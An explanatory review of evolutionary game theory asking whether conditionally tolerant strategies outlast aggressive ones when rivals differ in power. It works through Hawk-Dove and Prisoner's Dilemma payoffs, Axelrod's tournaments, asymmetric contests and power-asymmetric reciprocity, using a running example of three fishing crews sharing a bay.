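# Do tolerant strategies outlast aggressive ones when rivals differ in power?

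## The question and the games used to study it

Agents that meet repeatedly often differ in strength. Broadly, a stronger agent can either attack a weaker one and take what it has, or leave it alone as long as the weaker one does the same. Biologists have asked which policy lasts among animals, political scientists among states, economists among people in laboratories and, more recently, computer scientists among software agents. Most of them use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and especially evolutionary game theory, in which strategies that earn more than others become more common.

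Suppose three crews fish the same small bay, one from a trawler, one from a motorboat and one from a rowing boat. They go out every morning, know each other by sight, and remember who cut whose nets last month. The trawler crew could drive the rowers off the best ground on any day, at a small risk to its own gear. It could also let them fish there as long as they leave its nets alone.

*Aggression* means attacking, exploiting or seizing from a rival that has not attacked first, such as driving the rowers off when they have done nothing. Cutting the nets of a crew that cut yours yesterday does not count. *Conditional tolerance* means leaving a rival alone, or cooperating with it, as long as it does not attack first, such as letting the rowers fish while they behave. The condition matters because a crew that never hits back encourages others to take from it.

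Conditional tolerance needs *recognition*, the ability to tell rivals apart and remember what each has done. *Reputation* is information about how an agent has treated others that is available to agents it has not yet met. For example, a fourth crew may have heard in the next harbour what the trawler crew is like.

*Power* is an advantage over a rival, and it takes at least four forms. The trawler crew wins fights. The motorboat crew might own the only ice house on the bay, which lets it control the others' payoffs without fighting. A crew with money in the bank has accumulated resources and can sit out a bad season. A crew that knows another bay is free to refuse interaction, which overlaps with *partner choice*, the ability to decide whom to deal with. A crew can have one of these advantages without the others. If only a rowing boat can get through the shallows to the next bay, the rowers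 have the power to refuse interaction with a crew that beats them in every fight.

### Three ways to outlast a rival

"Outlast" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a rare alternative cannot displace a strategy once most of the population uses it, that the strategy spreads when it is rare, or that the particular agents who use it are still alive at the end. A strategy that meets the first definition is called an *evolutionarily stable strategy*. *Evolutionarily stable payoff matrix in hawk–dove games* (Király, Varga and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price devised the concept to explain why fights between males of the same species so often end without serious injury.

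The *Hawk-Dove game* (also called Chicken or, in a related form, Snowdrift) grew out of that puzzle and is enough to distinguish the three meanings. Two agents contest a resource. A hawk fights for it, while a dove yields to a hawk and splits the resource with another dove. Suppose the resource is worth 4 points and an injury takes 10 points from the loser of a fight. Two hawks each have an even chance of winning, so each expects (4 − 10)/2 = −3 points. Each entry in the table is the payoff to the agent named at the left.

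| | Rival plays Hawk | Rival plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −3 | 4 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 2 |

A single hawk among doves earns 4 per encounter, while doves earn 2 from each other, so hawks spread when rare. In a population of only hawks, each averages −3, and a lone dove does better by earning 0. Each strategy can therefore invade the other when rare but cannot resist invasion when common. When the loss from injury exceeds the value of the prize, the stable state is a mixture in which the share of hawks equals the value of the prize divided by the loss from injury, here 4/10. At that point both strategies average 1.2.

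If the injury is fatal, the 10 points stand for the offspring the loser will never have. In the stable mixture, a hawk meets another hawk in four encounters out of ten and loses half of those fights, so each encounter kills it with probability 0.2. After ten encounters, about 11% of the original hawks are alive, along with all of the original doves. The hawks' share of the population stays the same because the winning hawks have enough extra offspring to replace the dead. A biologist who counts strategies would call this a draw, but a fishing crew or a state that cares about its own survival has reason to say that the doves outlast the hawks.

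### The Prisoner's Dilemma, played once and played often

The other standard game fits the crews' nets better than their fishing ground. Suppose that raiding a neighbour's net brings the raider one basket of fish and costs the owner three, because most of the catch escapes through the hole. Each morning each crew either raids (game theorists say it defects) or leaves the other's net alone (it cooperates). Leaving the net alone has a cost *c* of 1 to the crew that holds back and a benefit *b* of 3 to the crew that it spares. Taking a morning on which both raid as zero, the payoffs are these:

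| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | −1 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 0 |

This is a *Prisoner's Dilemma* because each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The version with a single *b* and a single *c* is called the donation game.

Cassese (2018), in *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities*, notes that in both games each side is tempted to be aggressive and mutual aggression hurts both. The games differ in the best response to an aggressor. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is to defect as well, and mutual defection is the only *Nash equilibrium*, a state in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. In the Hawk-Dove game the best response to a hawk is to back down, so one player fighting while the other yields is an equilibrium, and there are two of these,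 one for each assignment of roles. Whether the weaker party in a real conflict gains anything in the short run by standing up to an attacker therefore depends on which game the conflict resembles.

When the Prisoner's Dilemma is played once, both agents defect by raiding each other. They also defect in every round if they know how many rounds there will be. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both defect there. That leaves no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so both defect then too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. The outcome can change when the agents don't know which round will be the last. Let *w* be the *continuation probability*, the chance that the same two agents meet again after each round. The expected number of rounds is then 1/(1 − *w*), which is four when *w* is 0.75.

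The literature relies mostly on three simple strategies. *Always defect* never cooperates. *Tit for tat* cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. *Grim trigger* cooperates until the partner defects once, and then defects forever. The last two are forms of conditional tolerance that differ only in how long they punish a defection.

Two tit-for-tat players each earn *b* − *c* in every round, so each expects (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) in total. An agent that always defects against tit for tat collects *b* in the first round and nothing afterwards. Tolerance therefore pays better if

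(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *b*.

Multiply both sides by 1 − *w*, cancel *b*, and what remains is *wb* > *c*, or

***w* > *c*/*b*.**

There is a quicker way to see it. Leaving the net alone today costs *c*. With probability *w* there is a tomorrow, and in that tomorrow the partner's good behaviour is worth *b*. The same inequality covers a crew that raids once and then makes amends, and it also comes out if the partner plays grim trigger. For the fishing crews *c*/*b* is 1/3, so a chance of meeting again of 0.75 is more than enough. The expected totals at that value are:

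| | Partner plays tit for tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat** | 8 | −1 |
| **Always defect** | 3 | 0 |

A lone defector among tit-for-tat players earns 3 while everyone else earns 8, so defection cannot spread. But a lone tit-for-tat player among defectors earns −1 while everyone else earns 0, so tit for tat cannot spread from a single player. With these payoffs, if agents meet at random, tit-for-tat players must make up more than a sixth of the population before they earn more than the defectors do.

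Reciprocity can hold when *w* > *c*/*b*, but meeting this condition does not guarantee that players will reach it. When the future is long enough, the repeated game has many equilibria, including mutual cooperation and mutual defection. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) simulated pairs of learners that began with random strategies and kept any small change that raised their own payoff. Cooperation had a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, and the game ran for many rounds. About 6% of the pairs ended in mutual cooperation, while the overwhelming majority settled into mutual defection.

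### Axelrod's tournaments

The belief that tolerant strategies nevertheless do well goes back largely to the political scientist Robert Axelrod. In 1979 he invited researchers who had written on the Prisoner's Dilemma to submit computer programs that would play it, and fourteen did. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. In each round, both players got 3 points if they both cooperated and 1 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0. Two programs that always cooperated would therefore earn 600 points each over a game, and two that always defected would earn 200 each. The program with the most points in total won.

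Tit for tat, the simplest program submitted, won with an average of 504. Eight programs were "nice", Axelrod's word for never being the first to defect, and they took the first eight places with averages between 472 and 504. The best of the others averaged 401. Grim trigger, one of the nice programs, came seventh. It never cooperated again after a defection, so it lost many points against programs that defected occasionally and might have returned to cooperation.

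Axelrod then sent his full analysis to a second, larger field of entrants, who submitted 62 programs for games of uncertain length. Tit for tat won again. A more forgiving rule, tit for two tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament had anyone entered it. Maynard Smith entered it in the second, and it came twenty-fourth because other entrants had responded to the first tournament by writing programs that looked for opponents to exploit. Those programs did not prosper either. Axelrod replayed the second tournament as an ecology, with each program's numbers growing or shrinking according to its score. The one exploitative program that lasted any length of time declined steeply once the programs it exploited had disappeared. Axelrod attributed tit for tat's success to its being "nice, retaliatory, forgiving, and clear".

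In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) used the score table from the first tournament to test how much tit for tat's success depended on the tournament's design. They split the fifteen programs into three groups of five in all 756,756 possible ways and sent each group's winner to a final. Tit for tat won 11% of these tournaments, two other nice programs won 30% and 25%, and the eight nice programs together won 99.7%. This weakens the case for tit for tat as the best strategy but supports niceness, though all the scores came from the same fifteen programs.

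Their other finding, which bears more directly on power, is that tit for tat would have come last if Axelrod had ranked the programs by how many partners each one outscored. Tit for tat won on total points, but it can never outscore the partner it is playing because it never defects more often than that partner does. Across the field, the two rankings were essentially unrelated, and in a 2004 tournament with 223 programs, Rapoport and colleagues found that they were negatively correlated. Axelrod's scoring rewarded doing well overall, not beating each partner. Beating a neighbour may matter more when getting ahead today makes it possible to crush that neighbour tomorrow.

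### No strategy is unbeatable

Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton had also claimed that tit for tat is evolutionarily stable when the future is long enough. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that no pure strategy, meaning one that involves no randomness, is evolutionarily stable, including tit for tat. Bendor and Swistak (1995), in *Types of evolutionary stability and the problem of cooperation*, traced the disagreement to different senses of "stable". A strategy may be safe from any rival that would do strictly better but still be open to one that does equally well.

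*No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) explains how that second kind of rival can help bring down an established strategy. If a few agents that always cooperate join a population of tit-for-tat players, nobody defects, so the two types behave identically and earn the same. The number of unconditional cooperators can therefore grow by chance, but they cooperate even with defectors. With the fishing crews' numbers, once they exceed five ninths of the population, a defector earns more than anyone else and cooperation collapses. Always defect is vulnerable in the same indirect way. Suspicious tit for tat, which defects first and copies afterwards, behaves just like always defect among defectors, so it too can spread by chance. Once it is common enough, a strategy that opens with two cooperative moves can set off mutual cooperation and take over.

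García and van Veelen report that a path of this kind leads out of every equilibrium of the repeated game, however sophisticated the strategies are. In their simulations, populations of 512 and 1,024 agents evolved strategies with no limit on complexity, and cooperation rose, collapsed and rose again. The payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0, which are those of the fishing crews' game with one point added to each, and the continuation probability was 0.75. Cooperation was unstable even though the condition *w* > *c*/*b* held by a wide margin throughout.

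However, *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that a pure strategy can be stable if agents always have some chance of erring and the strategy is the best reply to itself after every possible sequence of moves. In the example above, tit for tat and always cooperate no longer behave alike once partners sometimes defect by accident, so always cooperate can no longer drift unnoticed into a population playing tit for tat. Real agents do err, so the result without mistakes is to that extent a worst case. Still, that result shows that no single policy, tolerant or aggressive, is safe among all possible rivals. It leaves open how long each policy tends to last, and against which rivals.

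### The assumption of equal power

Each of these results rests on an unstated assumption that the players are equally strong, so it may not hold when their strengths differ. In the donation game, both players face the same *b* and the same *c*. Tit for tat works because the partner can withdraw something worth *b*, and the derivation assumes that the rowers can hurt the trawler crew as badly as the trawler crew can hurt them. If they can't, each side needs its own condition, and the stronger side's condition may fail while the weaker side's holds.

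The tournaments kept the programs equal in two other ways. Points earned in one game gave no advantage in the next, and every program had to play every other for the full length of the match. No program could leave a bad partner or suffer *elimination*, the permanent removal of a losing agent from the competition.

In the Hawk-Dove game, two hawks that fight are equally likely to win, which gives each an expected payoff of −3. Király and colleagues replace this even chance with a probability that depends on the two fighters' abilities. If the prize stays at 4 and the injury at 10, but the trawler crew wins nine fights in ten, its expected payoff from a fight rises from −3 to +2.6, while the rowers' falls to −8.6. The risk of injury, which kept the hawks in check, now falls mostly on the rowers.

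Unequal power also makes possible an *opportunist strategy*, which reciprocates with equal or stronger agents and exploits weaker ones. In the bay, a motorboat crew using this strategy would respect the trawler's nets but empty the rowers' nets every morning. Conditional tolerance has to hold out against opportunists as well as against crews that raid everybody, and the opportunists are likely to be the harder rivals because they pick fights only where retaliation is weak.

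## Theory: when a stronger rival attacks and a weaker one yields

An opportunist can sometimes take what it wants without fighting, because the weaker crew may leave if both can see which of them would win. In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) worked out when natural selection should favour settling disputes this way. They noted that two rivals can differ in fighting ability, in how much the prize is worth to them, or in something that affects neither ability nor value, such as which of them arrived first. Any such difference can decide a contest without a fight, provided both sides can see it.

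### A contest with a clear favourite

Here, power means the ability to win fights. The trawler crew and the rowers arrive at the same fishing ground, which is worth *V* = 4 to either crew for the morning. Losing a fight now reduces a crew's payoff by *C* = 6 rather than 10. The trawler crew wins with probability *p* = 0.7, so its expected payoff from a fight is 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1, while the rowers' is 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 6 = −3. Each cell lists the trawler crew's payoff first.

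| | Rowers fight | Rowers yield |
|---|---|---|
| **Trawler crew fights** | 1, −3 | 4, 0 |
| **Trawler crew yields** | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |

The trawler crew does better by fighting whatever the rowers do. The rowers can work this out, and against a crew that is sure to fight they are better off with 0 than with −3. So they leave, the trawler crew takes all 4, and nobody bleeds. In general, fighting a rival that fights back pays if *pV* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or

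***p* > *C*/(*V* + *C*),**

which is 0.6 here.

This peace isn't tolerance, because the trawler crew is aggressive every morning, even if it never has to hit anyone. The rowers have attacked nobody and still lose everything, and behaving well would never get them a share. We can therefore learn little about how the strong treat the weak from how rarely they fight.

When *p* is between 0.5 and 0.6, the favourite expects a small loss from fighting a rival that is sure to fight, so two conventions are stable. Either the weaker side yields, or the weaker side fights and the stronger side backs off, which Maynard Smith and Parker call paradoxical. They doubted that the paradoxical convention is common in nature, because it requires animals to know for certain which of them is larger, in a species where size is a poor guide to winning.

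### Conventions and mistakes

When the rivals are equally strong, ownership can decide the contest by the same reasoning. Biologists call the rule "fight if you are the owner, yield if you are the intruder" *Bourgeois*. An animal in a Bourgeois population never fights and owns the prize in half its contests, so it averages 2. A lone hawk in that population takes 4 from each intruder but expects −1 from each fight with an owner, for an average of 1.5. A lone dove averages 1, so neither can spread. Without the convention, the population would settle at two thirds hawks and everyone would average about 0.67.

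Ownership changes between contests, so each animal gets a turn as owner, but the weaker rival usually stays weaker. A convention based on ownership is therefore closer to tolerance than one based on strength, although the mathematics of the two is almost the same.

Peter Hammerstein analysed contests in which rivals differ in both size and ownership. Matsumura and Kobayashi, in *A game model for dominance relations among group-living animals*, extended his model to any difference that group members recognise, such as length of stay in the group or birth order among sisters. They relied on Selten's result, in *A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts* (1988, first published in 1980), that no strategy involving randomness is stable when opponents always hold different roles. In the ordinary Hawk-Dove game, a mix of hawks and doves is stable because surplus hawks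 meet each other. When rivals always differ in strength, surplus hawks among the weak meet only the strong, so nothing brings their numbers back down.

Fights then happen mostly because animals misjudge their relative strength. In one version of Maynard Smith and Parker's model, half the animals are large, large ones always beat small ones, and each animal misjudges its rival's relative size one time in three. The rule "fight if the rival looks smaller, yield if it looks larger" is still stable when the harm from injury is between about a fifth of the prize's value and eighteen times that value. If the prize is worth 4 and an injury does 6 units of harm, their formulas imply a fight in about 18% of meetings, whereas animals that ignored size would fight in 44%.

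Another version resembles two rams butting heads. Each round gives both rams a clue about which is stronger, and each loss hurts more than the last. If the stronger ram wins every round, the loser leaves after the first. If it wins only 70% of rounds, the stable rule is to hold out until losing the third.

These results assume that a strategy spreads when it earns more than the population average. In *Pairwise interact-and-imitate dynamics*, Bilancini, Boncinelli and Campigotto (2021) studied agents that copy their opponent if the opponent did better than they did. A hawk always does better than a dove it meets and never does worse than a Bourgeois opponent, so agents only switch towards fighting. The ownership convention disappears and every agent becomes a hawk, earning −1 in the equal-strength game above. Whether a convention survives can therefore depend on whether agents imitate those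 who outscore their partners or those who do well overall.

### What the weaker side can threaten

So far we have considered each contest separately. But the crews meet every morning and remember what happened before, so the rowers can offer to split the fishing ground and threaten to fight every morning afterward if the trawler crew ever seizes all of it.

Take *p* = 0.7, with *w* again the continuation probability. Sharing earns the trawler crew 2 a morning, or 2/(1 − *w*) in total. Seizing the ground earns it 4 today and then 1 from each later fight, or 4 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Sharing is at least as good if

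2 ≥ 4(1 − *w*) + *w*,

which gives *w* ≥ 2/3. For other values of *p* from 0.6 upwards, the payoff of 1 becomes 10*p* − 6, and the condition becomes *w* ≥ 1/(5(1 − *p*)).

| Trawler crew's chance of winning | Its expected payoff from a fight | Smallest *w* that protects equal sharing | Expected number of meetings at that *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.80 | 5 |
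| 0.78 | 1.8 | 0.91 | 11 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 1 | no limit |

When the trawler crew's chance of winning, *p*, is 0.8, it expects as much from a fight as from taking half the ground. Above that threshold, which in general is (*V*/2 + *C*)/(*V* + *C*), it prefers fighting every morning to sharing equally. A trawler crew that wins nine fights in ten expects 3 from each fight, compared with 2 from sharing. The rowers can't make it accept 2 by any threat of their own, however long the two crews keep meeting. Other crews might be able to, by shunning or punishing it.

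The rowers could still ask for less than half. If they want a share *s* and leave the trawler crew 4 − *s*, the same comparison gives *s* ≤ 10*w*(1 − *p*). With *p* and *w* both at 0.9, their threat protects at most 0.9 out of 4. The largest share they can protect shrinks steadily as the power gap widens, and it reaches zero only when the stronger side cannot lose.

Matsumura and Kobayashi find the same limit of 0.8 without repetition. The animals in their model can play *retaliator*, which starts peacefully but fights if the rival does. A population of retaliators shares the prize, and sharing is stable as long as the stronger side's chance of winning is below 0.8.

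This stability is fragile, however. At *p* = 0.7, a weak retaliator that meets a strong attacker expects −3, while a weak dove gets 0. Once strong attackers are no longer rare, yielding does better than retaliating. As more weak animals yield, the reward for attacking rises from 1 to 4, which brings more attackers. The population shifts to dominance, and a few retaliators cannot reverse the shift because they just lose fights against the strong attackers around them.

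### When the threat is credible

Because of the same −3, the rowers' threat of endless fighting isn't *credible*, which in game theory means that carrying it out would be in their own interest when the time came. With *w* at 2/3, they can expect two more meetings after an attack, so they would lose 6 points on average by fighting each time and none by giving in. A trawler crew that understands this will attack and wait for the rowers to give in.

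A shorter threat can do better. Suppose an attack leads to exactly three mornings of fighting, after which the crews go back to sharing, and rowers who skip any of those fights never get a share again. If *w* is 0.9, the rowers expect at the start of the punishment to lose about 8.1 points in the three fights and gain about 14.6 from the sharing that follows, so they fight. The trawler crew expects 20 from sharing throughout and about 19.6 from attacking once, so the threat just deters it. This scheme needs *w* to be at least about 0.84, compared with 0.67 for the endless threat. At *p* = 0.7, making the threat believable therefore raises the expected number of meetings needed from three to six or seven.

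Even then, it works only if both crews expect it to. It is also an equilibrium for the rowers to submit from the first morning, whatever the value of *w*, and the trawler crew does far better under that outcome. The model doesn't determine which equilibrium the crews will reach. If the rowers come to believe that sharing will never resume, they have no reason to fight, so the trawler crew benefits from encouraging that belief.

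Instinct might solve the problem where calculation fails, because an animal that always hits back does so whether or not it is worthwhile. Parker and Rubenstein, in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, call what an animal does when it fights its "reserve strategy". In their analysis, a convention is stable only if the reserve strategy does enough damage, but animals that follow the convention normally never use it. Selection acts only weakly on unused behaviour, so readiness to retaliate could fade by chance, much as unconditional cooperators can drift into a population playing tit for tat.

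Occasional mistakes help to stabilise tit for tat, but they may destabilise a weak retaliator, because it loses 3 points in every accidental fight, with nothing to offset the loss unless fighting back leads to future sharing.

The threat needs no such support if the weaker side values the prize enough. At *p* = 0.7, fighting would be in the rowers' own interest if the ground were worth more than 14 to them and losing still cost 6. Matsumura and Kobayashi therefore predict serious fights between unequal rivals when the resource is especially valuable to the weaker one.

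### How past fights turn into rank

Animals that meet for the first time rarely know *p*. They learn it by fighting, which can also change it. An animal that has just won is more likely to win again (the *winner effect*), and one that has just lost is more likely to lose again (the *loser effect*). Either effect may come from a change in confidence as much as from an injury.

*A Game-Theoretical Winner and Loser Model of Dominance Hierarchy Formation* (Kura, Broom and Kandler, 2016) models groups of animals that all start equally strong. In each round, two of them meet at random. Each fights if its strength divided by its rival's is above a threshold set by evolution. An animal's chance of winning a fight is its share of the pair's combined strength. Winning multiplies its strength by a fixed factor, losing reduces it, and retreating leaves it unchanged.

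Suppose a win adds 20% to a rival's strength and a defeat removes 20%. After one fight between equals, the winner's chance in a rematch is 0.6. After two straight wins it is 0.69, and after four it is 0.84. If the pair then competed for the fishing ground, luck in four early fights would have made one of them too strong for the other to defend an equal share. An early attack can therefore bring an advantage in later fights as well as the prize at stake, which gives rivals a reason for aggression that the single contest leaves out.

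Kura and colleagues found that a single best threshold evolves rather than a mixture of bold and timid types. Ranks form quickly, and after that no two animals both choose to fight. They also report that in Dugatkin's earlier models, a winner effect alone produced a full order from top to bottom, while a loser effect alone settled only who was at the top.

In a large group, an animal that learns every rank through its own fights has many rivals to test, 19 in a group of 20. An animal that watches others can avoid some of those fights. If B has beaten A, and A sees C beat B, A can infer that C would probably beat it too. Doi and Nakamaru (2023), in *Heuristics Facilitates the Evolution of Transitive Inference and Social Hierarchy*, simulated populations in which some animals reason this way from a limited set of acquaintances and others rely on their own past contests.

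Inference won out because it established the ranks sooner. It worked even without knowledge of every pair in the group, as long as the animals that used it watched many of the same acquaintances. Earlier simulations that Doi and Nakamaru review suggest that the advantage depends on how much harm losing a fight does. When that harm only slightly exceeds the value of the prize, fights are frequent and an accurate estimate from an animal's own contests works better. When the harm is much greater, settling the order quickly is better, even if the order is partly wrong.

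A dominance order can fail to match the animals' actual strength. In Matsumura and Kobayashi's model, an ageing dominant animal can keep its place after its chance of winning has dropped below one half, because the rival it used to beat still stands to lose too much by challenging it. If the prize is worth 4 and an injury means a loss of 6, the old animal keeps its place until its chance of winning falls to 0.4. Doi and Nakamaru, citing their earlier work, report that a shorter memory can help, because forgetting old results lets the ranks move back towards actual strength.

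The animals in these models remember who won but not who started the fight, so a strong animal that leaves others alone gets the same deference as one that robs them. Conditional tolerance needs a different kind of memory. In *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game*, Hall, Porter and Dawkins (2020) observe that biologists have mostly studied unequal division with Hawk-Dove models and sharing with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and argue that a single modified Hawk-Dove game can produce both.

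Serious fights are rare under both dominance and sharing backed by retaliation, so an observer has to tell the two apart by who gets the food. In Matsumura and Kobayashi's model, the same animal gets it every time under dominance. Under sharing, both animals get some, and when one occasionally attacks, the other fights back. Matsumura and Kobayashi expect clear dominance between rivals of very different strength and less of it between closely matched ones, such as the many pairs of wild or captive animals whose ranks are hard to tell.

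### The weak rival with nothing to lose

Yielding makes sense only if an animal saves something by it. Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, pointed out that the value of winning (*V*) and the cost of losing a fight (*C*) depend on how everyone else behaves. Suppose that animals breed only if they hold a territory, that territories last, that vacant ones are rare, and that everybody respects owners. Winning a territory is then worth a great deal, because the winner will keep it. Universal respect for owners also removes an intruder's reason to retreat, because an intruder that retreats will probably never breed and so loses almost nothing by fighting, even if it dies.

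In the contest for the fishing ground, the weaker side gains by fighting if (1 − *p*)*V* > *pC*. Its cost of losing must therefore fall from 6 to below about 1.7 when *p* = 0.7, or below about 0.44 when *p* = 0.9. If the cost is zero, any chance of winning is enough. Grafen calls this the *desperado effect*. It applies to any difference, which can be one in adult size, that leaves some individuals on the losing side for life.

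Age is an exception when the young defer to the old, because a young animal that waits will have its turn. Short-lived territories are another exception. Speckled wood butterflies defend patches of sunlight on the forest floor, and an intruder that gives way can find another patch within a couple of hours.

Grafen also warned that desperados may be hard to spot. An intruder looking for the weakest owner will probe many territories and withdraw from most of them, so an observer will record many cases of apparent respect for ownership and few all-out fights. Even so, the evidence is mixed. *Surplus territory contenders in male red winged blackbirds* reports results that do not fit the prediction that excluded males fight to the death.

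If the effect is real, it gives a strong rival a selfish reason for restraint, even when the weaker one can't punish it. Rowers who lose the ground every morning and have no other bay to go to no longer have any use for their boat, so they can risk it in an attack without losing anything useful. If the trawler crew leaves them a corner of the ground, the crew catches fewer fish, but the rowers have a living to lose if they attack.

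## Theory: reciprocity when one side gains less from it

A strong crew can hurt a weak one without fighting it. Suppose the crews can only raid each other's nets, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier. A trawler crew that raids the rowers' only net ruins their week, while the rowers can take only a little of what the trawler's many nets hold. If the trawler crew stops cooperating, the rowers can therefore do it much less harm by doing the same.

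### What the stronger side gets back

Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas*, added this difference to the donation game. They define power as control over the other player's payoff, specifically the ability to give a larger benefit. When both players cooperate, the stronger one gives (1 + α)*b* and receives (1 − α)*b*, where α is 0 between equals and approaches 1 as the gap widens. Cooperating has the same cost *c* for both. The two benefits always add up to 2*b*, so if cooperation fails as α rises, the cause is how the benefits are divided, not a change in their total.

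With *b* = 1, *c* = 0.4 and α = 0.5, the payoffs are these, the stronger side's first:

| | Weaker side cooperates | Weaker side defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Stronger side cooperates** | 0.1, 1.1 | −0.4, 1.5 |
| **Stronger side defects** | 0.5, −0.4 | 0, 0 |

Between equals, tit for tat pays better than always defecting if *w* > *c*/*b*. The stronger side now gets back (1 − α)*b* instead of *b*, so its condition becomes

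***w* > *c*/((1 − α)*b*).**

For the weaker side, the same substitution gives *w* > *c*/((1 + α)*b*), which gets easier to satisfy as the gap grows. Cooperation needs both conditions, so the stronger side's, which is stricter, is the binding one.

| α | Smallest *w* for the stronger side | Smallest *w* for the weaker side | Expected meetings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 2.1 |
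| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 5 |
| 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.26 | 9 |
| 0.6 | impossible | 0.25 | no limit |

At α = 0.6, the stronger side gets back 0.4, exactly what it gives up by showing restraint. It therefore has no net gain to protect, however often the two meet.

Reciprocity is also harder to start when the sides are unequal. A lone reciprocator can't spread among defectors, whether or not the sides are equal. If *w* is 0.9 and the sides are equal, tit for tat does better than always defect once about 7% of partners play it. At α = 0.5, the weak do better with tit for tat once 4% of the strong play it, but the strong do better with it only once 44% of the weak play it.

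The model leaves out the possibility that the weaker side could offer gifts in return for better treatment, though it gains enough from cooperation to do so. At α = 0.6, mutual cooperation earns the weak a net 1.2 a round and the strong nothing. Suppose the rowers leave a gift worth 0.2 on the trawler's deck every morning, as long as the trawler crew cooperates. The trawler crew's gross benefit is now 0.6, and its condition for reciprocity falls to *w* > 0.67. The rowers' condition rises only to *w* > 0.375. Reciprocity survives because the rowers contribute more to it, much as they could earlier protect a small share of the fishing ground when they couldn't protect half.

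### Unequal means and unequal productivity

Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, analysed public goods games, in which players pay into a common fund that benefits everyone. In these games, power means accumulated resources. According to Colnaghi and colleagues' summary, extreme inequality in starting resources prevents reciprocal cooperation, but unequal starting resources can promote it when the rewards of cooperation are also unequal.

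A fund with two members shows how this can happen. The trawler crew and the rowers pay for dredging the harbour. Each crew has an endowment *e* to spend every season, its work multiplies the money by *r*, and the crews share the proceeds equally. A crew that pays in gets half of its own product back, so paying costs it *e*(1 − *r*/2). The other crew's payment is worth half of that crew's product. Putting these in place of *c* and *b* in the usual condition gives the smallest *w* at which both crews keep paying:

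| Endowments (trawler, rowers) | Both multiply by 1.5 | Trawler multiplies by 1.8, rowers by 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 6, 4 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 4, 6 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 8, 2 | impossible | 0.67 |

When the crews are equally productive, any inequality in money makes cooperation harder, because the richer crew gives up more and gets less back. When the trawler crew is more productive, giving it somewhat more money lowers the threshold from 0.44 to 0.30. The trawler crew loses little by paying in, since it recovers 90% of what it spends, and its larger payments give the rowers more to lose. But when the money is split 9 to 1 in the trawler crew's favor, cooperation is again impossible.

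When both sides have equal endowments but unequal productivity, the less productive side is more tempted to stop contributing. In the donation game, the stronger side is more tempted, because neither side gets back any of what it gives. Knowing which side can give more is therefore not enough to predict which side will stop cooperating.

### When strength changes from one meeting to the next

Colnaghi and colleagues also studied agents whose strength varies between interactions, as when food or health changes, instead of staying fixed. Each agent is equally likely to be strong or weak in any given interaction, so half of its interactions are with an equal, a quarter with someone stronger and a quarter with someone weaker. An agent plays either tit for tat or always defect in each of these three situations, which makes eight strategies. One plays tit for tat with everybody, one defects against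 everybody, and the other six discriminate by relative strength. One of those six, the opportunist, defects only against weaker partners.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the opportunist is never stable. When two opportunists of unequal strength meet, the stronger defects, and the weaker loses 0.4 in the first round and gets nothing in return. An agent that also defects when it is weak avoids this loss and does better. This agent plays tit for tat with equals and defects across ranks, a strategy that is stable in part of the range that Colnaghi and colleagues examined. The opposite strategy, which cooperates only across ranks, is also stable in part of that range.

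A strategy that is stable once common may still be unlikely to become common. The team therefore simulated finite populations in which more successful agents are more likely to reproduce and new strategies appear rarely. Cooperating only with equals did best in a narrow range of *w*, and only in populations of 500 or more. Cooperating only with unequals never did best. Otherwise selection favoured defecting against everybody when *w* was low and playing tit for tat with everybody when it was high.

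The Snowdrift game changes the outcome. Now the two crews have a job to do, such as clearing the harbour mouth, and both benefit if either of them does it. The work costs 0.8 in total. They can split it, or one of them can do it all. With α = 0.5 again:

| | Weaker side works | Weaker side shirks |
|---|---|---|
| **Stronger side works** | 0.1, 1.1 | −0.3, 1.5 |
| **Stronger side shirks** | 0.5, 0.7 | 0, 0 |

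The weaker side would rather do the whole job and earn 0.7 than leave it undone. Opportunists no longer hinder each other, because the weaker one is willing to work while the stronger one shirks. With these payoffs, the opportunist strategy is stable when *w* is between 0.4 and 0.8, and tit for tat with everybody is stable above 0.8. In the simulated populations, the opportunist outcompeted both even-handed strategies when repetition was low to moderate, and tit for tat with everybody overtook it when repetition was high.

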